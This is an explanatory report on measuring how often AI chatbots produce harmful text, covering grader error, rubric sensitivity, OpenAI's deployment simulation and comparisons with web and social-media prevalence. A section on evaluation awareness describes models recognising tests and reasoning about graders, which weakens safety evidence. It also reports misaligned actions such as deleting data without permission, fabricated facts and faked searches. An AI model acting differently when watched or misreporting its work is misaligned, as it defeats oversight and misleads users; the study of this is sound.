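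The same study's main autograder agreed better with a human rater, with a kappa of 0.86 on 185 replies. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), autograders reached a kappa of 0.71 to 0.74 against three human raters on 80 samples, and agreed with the raters at least as well as the raters agreed with one another. Results were poorer for mental health conversations. *MHSafeEval* (2026) reports a kappa of only 0.33 to 0.39 on 100 counselling dialogues, despite raw agreement of 78% to 87%. Most dialogues in that sample were harmful, which can lower kappa even when raters mostly agree.

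How much judges agree depends heavily on the subject matter. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six models as judges. The models were fairly consistent about violence and much less so about advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a model should not give it at all, while the other judges mostly rated it safe. This disagreement is about policy, so a more accurate judge would not settle it.

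Agreement among models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, since models can make the same mistakes. In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had pairs of students and three large models rate replies to 984 prompts. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement was 0.70 to 0.79 among the large models but only 0.53 to 0.60 between the models and the students. The students also rated more of the replies harmful than the models did. The students' ratings were an imperfect standard too, scoring 0.66 against those of two experts on a smaller set.

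Several other checks also found more missed harm than false alarms. In *UDHRBench*, three of the four judges missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable replies, one of them by as much as twenty to one. The fourth, ChatGPT, flagged acceptable replies more often than it missed violations.

A grader can agree with people on most replies and still miss much of the harm if its errors are mostly in one direction. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), the autograder agreed with people on 93% of 200 replies, but 13 of its 14 errors were harmful replies that it had called safe. The sample contained 100 replies that the grader had called harmful and 100 that it had called safe, so about 13% of its "safe" verdicts were wrong. If the same proportions held in a test where the grader flagged 10% of replies, the true rate of harmful replies would be 0.10 × 99% + 0.90 × 13%,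 or about 21.6%, and the grader would have missed more than half of them.

### Correcting for grader error

If testers know how often a grader errs, they can correct the rate it produces. Let p be the true share of harmful replies, s the share of harmful replies that the grader catches and f the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. The share of all replies that it flags, q, is then

q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

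Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for autograders. The table shows one grader, with an s of 90% and an f of 0.2%, applied to 100,000 replies in two situations.

| | Harm is rare | Harm is common |
| --- | --- | --- |
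| True rate, p | 0.1% | 50% |
| Harmful replies flagged | 90 | 45,000 |
| Harmless replies flagged | 200 | 100 |
| Flagged share, q | 0.29% | 45.1% |
| Share of flags that are right | 31% | 99.8% |

When one reply in 1,000 is harmful, the grader reports almost three times the true rate, and more than two thirds of its flags are wrong. This is because harmless replies are so numerous that a 0.2% error rate among them produces more flags than the harmful replies do. When half the replies are harmful, the grader's figure is about a tenth too low, and nearly every flag is right. The formula recovers the true rate in both cases. In the rare case, (0.29% − 0.2%) / (90% − 0.2%) is about 0.1%.

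A grader that is good enough for a test made of harmful requests can therefore be unusable for ordinary traffic. False flags also matter on some tests, where the measured failure rate is low. If Anthropic's grader had an f of 0.2%, false flags would account for about two fifths of Fable 5.1's 0.47% failure rate on claude.ai.

The difficulty is that testers have to estimate s and f, usually by having people label a sample of replies. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate, which in the notation used here is

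[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/m₀ + p²s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

The grader labels n replies. To measure its errors, people label a separate set, of which m₀ are harmless and m₁ are harmful. When harm is rare and n is large, almost all the uncertainty in the estimated harm rate comes from estimating f on the harmless replies. In the rare case above, 1,000 harmless replies would leave a standard error of about 0.16 percentage points, which is larger than the rate itself. Reducing the error to 0.01 points would take about 250,000 harmless replies.

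Having people check every flag takes far less work. In the example where harm is rare, they would check 290 replies and confirm that 90 are harmful. Dividing 90 by s, the share of harmful replies that the grader flags, gives the true total of 100. But testers still need to know s, which is hard to estimate because the ten harmful replies that the grader missed are among more than 99,000 others.

A grader that misses most of the harm gives a poor estimate of the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a grader that caught only about a fifth of the faults in customer-service-style agents. If it reported faults in 10% of cases, the true rate would be between 29% and 56%, depending on how often it raised false flags. It flagged nothing in one set of conversations, and no formula can recover a true rate from that result. A reported rate of 0% is reassuring only if the testers also show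 that the grader can find harm.

Comparing models requires separate values of s and f for each one. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which a new version of a system raises the true pass rate from 63% to 65%, but the measured rate falls by 0.25 points because the grader recognises 90% of the old version's good outputs and only 87% of the new one's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one set of error rates for both models can make the corrected comparison favour the wrong model.

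The refusal-phrase error is a plausible source of this problem, since refusal training teaches models the phrases that mislead classifiers. Suppose two models each give harmful replies 10% of the time, but one always begins with the apologetic refusal. Ignoring false flags, WildGuard would flag about 6.7% of the plain model's replies and 3.0% of the apologetic model's. Refusal training that only added the apology would therefore seem to have halved the rate of harmful replies.

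### Who sets the rubric

Correcting a rate assumes that each reply has a right answer, but that answer depends on the rubric. Fable 5.1's advice on safer drug injection would fail a strict rubric but could pass a lenient one, and the choice of rubric can change the rate more than switching to a new model does.

Even small changes in the wording of an autograder's instructions can change the measured rate of harmful text. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of the instructions for one autograder, Claude Sonnet 4.6, all with the same definition of harm. The grader then judged six models' replies to 400 harmful requests. DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the version. It was 15.3% when the instructions called the grader a "senior AI safety evaluator" and 33.3% when they called it a "seasoned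 content safety specialist" and differed in other small ways.

Large differences between models persisted across the reworded instructions, but small ones did not. Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked safer than GLM-5, a Chinese model, under some versions and less safe under others. The rate for copyright requests varied most, by 39.6 percentage points, while the rate for harassment stayed at zero under every version. Zhang had no human labels and so could not determine which version was most accurate. But the results show that a developer could try several reasonable wordings and report the most flattering result, and readers could not tell unless the developer also published the instructions.

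For the figures in their system cards, developers usually write the policy, choose the requests and set the rubric. Some also grade their models with models of their own, as Meta did in its experiment on safety data for Llama 2. A model may be lenient towards replies like its own, though Zhang's results give no clear sign of this. Under one of the strictest versions, Sonnet flagged 21.9% of its own replies, a higher share than for three of the other five models. In the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, GPT-4o-Mini evidently passed all of the advice it had written, but most of the other judges passed nearly all of it too.

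A shared blind spot is a more likely problem than favouritism. If a developer uses one classifier both to filter the training data and to grade the finished model, any abuse it misses stays in the data and goes uncounted in the score. Hartmann and colleagues describe this happening with Perspective API, and argue that a measuring tool should be independent of what it measures. Zhou and colleagues partly met that standard. They used a Claude model to grade five models from other companies, but their second grader, used only as a check, was GPT-4o, one of the five.

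## How often harmful text appears in ordinary use

Most chatbot users want nothing harmful, so harmful replies are much rarer in ordinary use than in tests made up of harmful requests. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI graded a sample of the replies GPT-5.4 gave to ChatGPT users in March 2026. At most 0.27% contained disallowed material such as harassment, sexual content or help with crimes.

That figure leaves out most bad advice. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) examined 15,555 real health conversations with ChatGPT. About one in five included a reply that their autograder rated high-risk.

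### How deployment simulation works

A company can grade real replies after it releases a model, but by then users have already seen the harmful ones. Williams and colleagues tested a way to estimate the production rate beforehand, called deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of real conversations with the current model, and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
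2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the new replies with automated tools for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each category, then count the replies that the grader flags. The flagged share is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real replies in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

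Suppose a user exchanges ten messages with GPT-5.2 about a divorce, then asks for help with an angry letter. The simulation keeps the whole exchange, and GPT-5.4 writes only the next reply. The simulation therefore does not show how the user would have reacted to GPT-5.4, but simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments.

The grader, another OpenAI model called GPT-5 Thinking, checked for 11 kinds of disallowed content and nine other faults, such as lying about the results of a web search. The 1.3 million conversations included about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of three earlier models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" versions, which reason before they reply.

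The sample left out OpenAI's employees, its coding tool Codex and everyone who reached the models through the API, as well as the business accounts, temporary chats and other traffic mentioned earlier. The published rates could be too low for OpenAI's traffic as a whole, because someone with an embarrassing or illegal request may well prefer a temporary chat, and companies that use the API write their own system prompts.

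The forecasts were informative but rough, generally falling within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For the nine main categories of disallowed content, the GPT-5.4 forecasts added up to 208 flagged replies per 100,000, about a quarter below the 274 that the grader later found in real use. The researchers finalised these forecasts after the model's release but before looking at its production data.

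A much simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would have the same rates as GPT-5.2, did about as well overall. The simulation came closer than this forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Its worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which better engineering might fix.

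Researchers outside OpenAI cannot sample its private logs, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts correctly picked the better of two models 64% of the time. An outside group could use the same conversations to compare companies, though old ChatGPT conversations may not resemble what people now ask Claude or Gemini.

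### The rates for GPT-5.4

The table compares GPT-5.4's replies in real use with its failures on OpenAI's hard test prompts, which come from conversations where earlier models had failed. "Wrongdoing" means complying with requests about illegal conduct. "Violence" means disallowed depictions of gore or injury, and "self-harm" means unsafe help with self-harm or suicide.

| Category | Real use, per 100,000 replies | Real use, % | Hard test prompts, % |
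| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 0.110 | 6.7 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 0.063 | 21.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 0.039 | 5.7 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 0.016 | 2.9 |
| Violence | 13.7 | 0.014 | 16.9 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 0.012 | 3.4 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 0.011 | 0.0 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 0.005 | 0.0 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 0.004 | 1.3 |

The nine production rates add up to about 274 per 100,000, or 0.27%. The share of replies with at least one flag may be lower, because a reply that combines a threat with a racial slur could count under both harassment and hate. The rates also come from raw autograder counts, without the correction for grader error described earlier.

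Sexual content and harassment make up 63% of the total. Some of this may be fiction the user wanted, which can break OpenAI's policy without hurting anyone. Unsafe help with self-harm is far rarer, at about one reply in 27,000, but a single case could be much more serious.

There is no standard factor for converting a model's failure rate on hard prompts into its failure rate in real use. GPT-5.4 failed on 21% of the hard prompts about harassment, about 330 times its rate in real use. The ratio was about 60 for sexual content and more than 1,200 for violence. GPT-5.4 did not fail on any hard prompts about extremism or non-violent wrongdoing, though both kinds of failure occurred in real use.

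Williams and colleagues tried to convert the hard-prompt scores with a separate formula for each category:

log q = α log x + β

Here x is the failure rate on hard prompts and q is the production rate. The researchers chose α and β to fit the three earlier models, then used the formula to predict GPT-5.4's production rate. For non-violent wrongdoing, it predicted 0.7 flagged replies per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4. With only three models to fit, some large errors were likely. Deployment simulation was more accurate than the formula in six of the nine categories.

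### Changes from one release to the next

Newer models did not always produce harmful text less often than older ones. The next table combines the nine categories into five groups and shows flagged replies per 100,000 in real use.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violent and non-violent wrongdoing | 66.2 | 43.3 | 38.1 | 27.3 |
| Sexual content, including minors | 71.8 | 62.4 | 95.9 | 122.5 |
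| Harassment and hate | 43.4 | 108.4 | 73.8 | 102.4 |
| Violence and extremism | 7.8 | 13.3 | 12.2 | 18.3 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Sum of all nine | 194.8 | 232.9 | 225.0 | 274.2 |

Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, help with illegal conduct fell by 59%, while harassment and hate more than doubled. The total rose by 41%. OpenAI could therefore truthfully say that its models had become less willing to help with crimes, even though harmful text had become more common.

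Differences between the models may not explain all of these changes. Rates also varied while the same model was in use, typically by more than they changed between releases. Users ask for different things at different times, and OpenAI sometimes updates a system prompt after release.

Simulation can help separate the model's effect from the users'. In real use, sexual content rose from 88.7 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 110.2 with GPT-5.4, but the simulated rate fell from 100.3 to 92.1. The real increase may therefore have come from a change in what users asked for, or from a feature of ChatGPT that the simulation didn't reproduce. Hateful content rose in both, so the new model was probably at least partly the cause.

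Results on hard prompts correctly predicted whether a category's production rate would rise or fall in only 16 of 27 cases, little better than the 13 or 14 expected from random guessing. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, for example, failures on the hard prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the production rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 20 cases.

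The hard prompts predicted poorly partly because every model scored 0% on extremism, so they could not predict a change in any of the three comparisons on that topic. Their predictions were correct in 16 of the other 24 cases. Williams and colleagues still recommend such tests for finding rare and severe failures.

### Why a low rate does not measure the safeguards

A production rate shows how common harmful text is, but not how common it would be without safeguards. Williams and colleagues did not test a version of GPT-5.4 without safeguards.

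The missing figure could greatly change the estimate of how much harmful text the safeguards prevent. Suppose, for illustration, that a model without safeguards always supplies disallowed text when a message invites it. If 0.5% of messages invite such text, a rate of 0.27% with safeguards would mean that they prevented a little under half of the harmful replies. If 5% of messages invite it, the same rate would mean that they prevented about 95%.

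The production rate reflects the whole product, including ChatGPT's system prompt, so even a large reduction may not be due entirely to built-in safeguards. Safeguards can also change what people ask, because someone who expects ChatGPT to refuse may never send the request or may use another model.

Deployment simulation could provide much of the missing comparison. OpenAI could have a helpful-only model write the next reply in the same conversations and grade the replies without showing them to any user. However, some of the conversations already contain refusals by the safeguarded model, and the helpful-only model may well refuse too when it continues them. This would make the safeguards look less effective than they are.

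### Whether models recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it does in real use. Williams and colleagues measured this evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 by giving complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asking whether each came from real use or a test. The copy correctly identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of conventional tests as tests.

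The copy also misclassified 5.38% of real conversations as tests, often because users were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils Deployment Simulation to predict AI risks* gives a similar figure, 5.12%, for simulated conversations. The conventional tests were easy to spot by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py.

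A model that can identify a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought for explicit reasoning that it was in a test. They found this in 0.018% of real conversations. In two groups of alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception and cheating, they found it in 1.2% and 26.8% of samples. Reasoning about how someone would grade or monitor the reply was much more common, appearing in 0.12% of real conversations and 62% to 76% of the alignment samples.

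None of these tested whether a model refuses harmful requests. Many requests in such tests probably look artificial too, but the study doesn't show how often models detect this or whether they refuse more often as a result.

Newer models show more signs of evaluation awareness. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 simulated coding tasks based on its employees' work and found such signs in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the original work, done by several models, the rate was 0.76%. Simulated coding may be easier to recognise than simulated chat because another model has to make up some of the tool results.

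Awareness did not seem to explain Astra's better behaviour on these tasks. Astra took 53% fewer seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting data without permission, than Sol did. When OpenAI considered only the tasks where neither model showed awareness, the reduction was about 57%. But this method can detect only awareness that appears in a model's chain of thought.

Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the maximum. It concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about how well aligned the model was.

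GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November 2026, showed more signs of awareness of being tested than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as reported in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Mowshowitz predicts that, without a change of course, later Astra models will always recognise tests. That prediction goes well beyond the evidence, but the trend makes results from conventional tests harder to trust.

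Anthropic has had the same problem. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested.

Production rates of harmful text are largely unaffected by models treating conversations as tests, because the rates come from real conversations. Only 2.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies in real use involved explicit reasoning that the conversation was a test.

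### What a clean test can rule out

A test that finds no harmful replies doesn't show that the rate is zero. If each reply independently has probability p of being harmful, the chance that n replies are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the value of p for which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 harmless replies, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Such a test cannot rule out GPT-5.4's combined rate of 0.27%, and a model with that rate would pass it about 7% of the time. Testers would need about 81,000 replies, all harmless, to rule out a rate as low as the one for self-harm, 3.7 per 100,000.

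Even very large samples contain few examples of the rarest harms. At 3.7 per 100,000, the 700,000 GPT-5.4 replies would include about 26 with unsafe help on self-harm. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 2.4 to 5.4 per 100,000. The apparent improvement from GPT-5.2's rate of 5.0, which rests on about ten cases, could easily be due to chance.

Finding a new kind of harm is harder than counting a known one. Williams and colleagues assumed that they would notice any new type of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in their sample. On that assumption, they could reliably detect new types that occur in at least 0.00286% of replies, or about 20 in 700,000. A type half as common would appear about ten times on average, so the sample would have a nearly even chance of containing fewer than ten examples, and they could miss it.

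Testing a random sample of conversations is unlikely to find a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A sample of 1 million would have only about a 10% chance of including one. Testers can oversample risky conversations and then correct for the oversampling. For example, if 1% of conversations concern weapons, testers could draw half of their sample from that group and count each of those conversations as one fiftieth of a conversation. This helps only if testers know which kinds of conversations are risky, and a new model's abilities may create dangers that no old conversation would reveal.

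### From a rate to a number of replies

A low rate can still mean a large number of harmful replies. At GPT-5.4's rates, a billion replies would include up to 2.7 million with disallowed content, of which about 37,000 would give unsafe help with self-harm.

ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in 2025, according to a study that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite. If each user received ten replies a week, the total would be 7 billion. At GPT-5.4's rates, up to 19 million of those replies would be disallowed, including about 260,000 on self-harm. The ten replies are an assumption, and OpenAI measured the rates on only part of its traffic, so these figures are only a rough guide to scale. Many of the disallowed replies probably hurt nobody, but even if only one in a thousand of the self-harm replies contributed to an injury, that would be about 260 injuries a week.

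### Harm that users did not ask for

The nine categories mostly cover text that a model should not write for anyone. They leave out false or unsuitable answers to ordinary questions, which appear to be more common. OpenAI's grader separately counted "fabricated facts", meaning information that GPT-5.4 presented as true even though its chain of thought indicated otherwise. It found 322.3 cases per 100,000 replies, more than in all nine categories together. The overall rate of false statements must be higher, because this count excludes mistakes that the model's reasoning did not reveal.

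False or incomplete health answers can be especially dangerous. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their full conversation histories, which ran from December 2022 to February 2026. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to score the safety of each health reply from 1 to 7, based on the likelihood and severity of harm and whether the reply included suitable precautions. They counted a conversation as high-risk if any of its health replies scored 3 ("somewhat unsafe") or lower.

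By that standard, 20.6% of health conversations were high-risk in Nigeria, 21.5% in India, 22.3% in Brazil and 26.3% in Pakistan. The rate was 33% to 48% for questions about symptoms or existing conditions, but 8% to 12% for general health information. In every country, more than half of the users who asked about health had at least one high-risk conversation.

One of the researchers read 128 high-risk conversations to see what had gone wrong. In 61, ChatGPT gave incorrect or harmful advice, and in 56 it failed to send the user to a professional or played down an urgent problem. In one case, it advised a parent against tuberculosis screening for an infant exposed to the disease.

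Some dangers are visible only to a grader who knows about the user. The researchers rescored 5,657 conversations after giving Gemini a profile of what each user had revealed in earlier chats, such as an ulcer or recent surgery. The share rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, depending on the country. It rose most for fitness advice, from 28–38% to 55–68%, because a routine that suits most people can injure someone with a medical condition.

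High-risk health conversations made up about 1.7% of all the conversations users donated, including those unrelated to health. That is about six times the combined rate for OpenAI's nine categories. The comparison is rough because one bad reply is enough to make a long conversation high-risk, while OpenAI counted single replies. The standards also differ, since a missing precaution can make a health reply high-risk even if the reply breaks none of the rules behind OpenAI's categories.

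The main weakness of the health study is its grading. A researcher read the 128 high-risk conversations and found a specific fault in each, which suggests few false alarms, but the researcher was not a clinician. Nobody checked how many dangerous replies Gemini had missed, so the true rate could be higher. The participants were paid online workers, and in India and Pakistan they were disproportionately young and male, so the results may not apply to ChatGPT users in general.

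Newer models did not give safer health advice in this study. The high-risk share rose steadily from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4o and GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries. It fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria, but the study included few conversations with that model. The researchers suggest that newer models may refuse less often and hold longer conversations. Longer conversations would raise the rate under this scoring method even if individual replies were no worse.

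Doctors have also found unsafe advice in chatbots' replies to ordinary medical questions. For *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) put 222 questions to four chatbots in late 2024. Doctors graded all 888 replies without knowing which chatbot had written them. They judged 5.0% of replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet unsafe, compared with 13.1% from Meta's Llama and 13.5% from GPT-4o. Several replies recommended giving water to babies, which can kill a young infant.

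Most of the questions were short, such as "How do you treat a baby with a high fever?", and the chatbots usually answered without asking for details. The researchers chose questions that ask for advice because wrong answers to these are the most dangerous. The rate for all medical questions would therefore probably be lower. Only one doctor graded each reply, and newer models have since replaced all four chatbots.

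Draelos and colleagues also estimated how many unsafe replies patients might receive. In the United States, 43 million patients ask chatbots a medical question at least once a month. If each asked only one question a month and 5% of the replies were unsafe, they would receive more than 2 million unsafe replies a month, or almost 6 million at GPT-4o's rate.

Models can also reply inappropriately in emotional conversations when the user hasn't requested harmful material. Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions*, gave 100 artificial prompts to each of five models. A researcher with experience as a psychotherapist checked the replies for problems such as claiming real feelings for the user or discouraging human friendships. The share of inappropriate replies ranged from 10% for Meta's Llama 4 Scout to 16% for GPT-4.1. The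 researchers designed some of the prompts to provoke bad replies, so these figures are not estimates for ordinary use.

OpenAI used a grader to look for a similar problem in real conversations and found that GPT-5.4 encouraged unhealthy emotional reliance in 32.1 of every 100,000 replies, or 0.03%. That is about one three-hundredth of the lowest rate in the companion study, but more than twice GPT-5.2's rate of 12.6 per 100,000. OpenAI's simulation did not predict this increase. An app built for companionship would probably have a higher rate than ChatGPT even with the same model, because far more of its conversations are about feelings and relationships.

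## Comparing generated text with human-written text

Published rates of harmful text in human writing range from about 4% of web pages to about 0.01% of views on Snapchat. GPT-5.4's rate of 0.27% in ordinary use can therefore look much better or much worse than the human rate, depending on the comparison, and doesn't show whether ChatGPT produces harmful text more or less often than people do. When researchers compared chatbots, web pages and forum threads on the same questions, the rates of dangerous advice were too close to tell apart.

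### The case for generated text

People who write online are sometimes angry or trying to cheat someone, and often nobody checks a post before it appears. Preference training rewards polite and cooperative replies, and most chatbot users want something ordinary, such as a cover letter or a spreadsheet formula. A model trained this way will almost never produce a slur or a threat when given such a task.

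Measurements of web text seem to support this argument. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) used a language model to label 3 million pages from three collections that developers use to train models. In Common Crawl, a largely unfiltered archive of the web, 4.1% of pages were toxic, including 2.2% for sexual content, 0.82% for illegal activities and 0.24% for ideological harm. The rate was 3.9% in FineWeb and 2.11% in C4, although both collections leave out pages with certain hateful or sexual keywords.

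At face value, a random web page is about 15 times as likely to be harmful as a GPT-5.4 reply. Sexual content is the largest category in both counts. Excluding it, about 1.9% of pages and 0.15% of replies are harmful, still a ratio of more than 12.

But a web page can be much longer than a chatbot's reply. Suppose a page is as long as n replies, and each reply-sized passage has an independent probability p of being toxic. Then

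1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 4.1%

If n is 10, p is 0.42%, only about one and a half times GPT-5.4's rate. If n is 15, p is 0.28%, almost the same as GPT-5.4's rate. But toxic passages probably cluster, since a pornographic page tends to be explicit throughout, so length is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Different graders also applied different policies to the pages and the replies.

A bigger problem is that this comparison is between replies to mostly ordinary requests and everything people publish, so the chatbot's low rate may partly reflect what its users ask for. The collections also count each page once, regardless of how many people read it, and models may have written some of the newer pages.

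### Views, posts and replies

Social platforms usually report prevalence, which Dobi and colleagues define as the share of views that went to content breaking a given policy. To estimate it, a company labels the content seen in a random sample of views. Facebook (2019) compared this to sampling air to measure pollution. A post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one.

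Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports that violent and graphic content made up 0.20–0.21% of Facebook views in the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.15–0.16% at the end of 2025. Meta attributes the increase to real-world events. Over the same period, nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, after Meta used language models to find content that its other systems missed. According to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, bullying and harassment made up 0.07–0.08% of Facebook views in early 2025.

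Other platforms publish a single figure for the share of views that go to content breaking any of their rules. Google's *Transparency Report* puts it at 0.08–0.09% for YouTube in the last quarter of 2024, excluding spam, down from 0.63–0.72% in late 2017. Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026) puts it at about 0.01% for Snapchat in the second half of 2025.

| Material | Unit | Harmful share | Per 100,000 |
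| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common Crawl, all toxic content | Pages | 4.1% | 4,100 |
| C4, all toxic content | Pages | 2.11% | 2,110 |
| Facebook, violent and graphic content, mid-2026 | Views | 0.20–0.21% | 200–210 |
| Facebook, bullying and harassment, early 2025 | Views | 0.07–0.08% | 70–80 |
| YouTube, all violations except spam, late 2024 | Views | 0.08–0.09% | 80–90 |
| Snapchat, all violations, late 2025 | Views | about 0.01% | about 10 |
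| Snapchat, harassment and bullying, late 2025 | Views | 0.00097% | 1.0 |
| Snapchat, hate speech, late 2025 | Views | 0.00018% | 0.2 |

GPT-5.4's rate for harassment, 63.4 per 100,000 replies, is slightly below Facebook's and about 65 times Snapchat's. These rates are a poor basis for comparing how politely ChatGPT and Snapchat's users write, because much of what people view on these platforms is photographs or video, and each company defines harassment differently.

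Counting views also gives a different result from counting posts. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 posts, ten (1%) are harmful. If moderators remove each harmful post after five views and the others get 100 views each, harmful posts receive 50 of 99,050 views, or 0.05%. If the harmful posts instead go viral and get 1,000 views each, they receive 9.2% of all views.

A chatbot's reply usually has one reader, so a rate per reply is closer to a rate per view than to a rate per post. However, that reader often asked for the text, as when a novelist wants a threatening speech for a villain. A threat on a social network usually reaches someone who didn't want it, so the same rate of threatening text could do much more damage there.

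### Why moderated text is not raw text

Prevalence is a poor guide to what people write because platforms remove some of it or show it to fewer users. Facebook (2021) described prevalence as the violating content that people see because the company missed it. Moderators are still reviewing some of that content, have wrongly left some of it up, and never noticed some of it.

Nobody outside Facebook knows how much its moderators catch, which makes it hard to work back from prevalence to the original rate. In 2021, Facebook said that, of the hate speech it removed, it had found more than 97% before any user reported it. Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram* cites internal documents in which Facebook's researchers estimated that the company acted on only 3% to 5% of hate speech.

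Both figures could be right, because the 97% covers only removed posts. If people write 1,000 hateful posts and Facebook removes 40, 39 of which it found itself, then it found 97.5% of the removed posts but left 960 online. The published prevalence would then be fairly close to the raw rate, unless Facebook also limited how many people saw the remaining posts. If moderators instead caught most hateful posts early, the raw rate could be many times higher than the published prevalence.

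Removals don't give the raw rate of harmful posts either. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put removals at less than 1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people posted on Facebook and Instagram that quarter. This count leaves out harmful posts that nobody caught and includes harmless ones that Meta removed by mistake. Meta estimated that roughly 9% of enforcement decisions on Facebook in the first half of 2026 were mistakes.

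Measured prevalence can also change without any change in users' behaviour. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) recorded a rise in nudity on Instagram from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% of views, but attributed it to better training for the reviewers who label the samples. For bullying, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* counts only cases that reviewers can recognise without a deeper understanding of the context, which would exclude a cruel private joke that only the victim understands. GPT-5.4's grader read the whole conversation, so it may have caught subtler cases.

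Critics of Meta report much larger changes than the company does. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* describes a report in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate blames the increase on Meta's January 2025 decision to cut back automated moderation. Meta's bullying figure for Facebook rose only from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in the months after the change. Meta and the Center probably counted different things over different periods, so their figures don't necessarily conflict. But if the Center is even partly right, the rate of abuse on a platform depends heavily on its moderation, and a figure from one platform can't be used as a measure of how people write in general.

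### Advice for victims of technology-facilitated abuse

A comparison is better when people and models answer the same questions. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison for technology-facilitated abuse, in which someone uses phones, online accounts or tracking devices to stalk or control another person. Ordinary security advice can endanger victims. Changing a password may alert an abuser who has been reading the account, and resetting a phone may destroy evidence.

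The researchers collected 3,267 posts from the Reddit forum r/Stalking, dated between 2014 and 2024. A language model turned the posts into short questions, and the researchers filtered out those that didn't concern technology or seemed to come from abusers. This left 2,797 questions from victims. In a check of 40 posts, 35 had question sets that were faithful to the post, asked for help and made sense on their own.

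The researchers compared three sources of advice:

- **Web pages.** They took the top ten Google results for each question, which gave them 27,162 usable pages.
- **Reddit threads.** They used the comments that each original post had received. For 2,476 of the questions there was at least one comment.
- **Chatbots.** In September 2025, they put 50 of the questions to five chatbots and collected 250 replies. Three were general-purpose models: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other two, HopeChat and Ruth, are chatbots for survivors of domestic violence.

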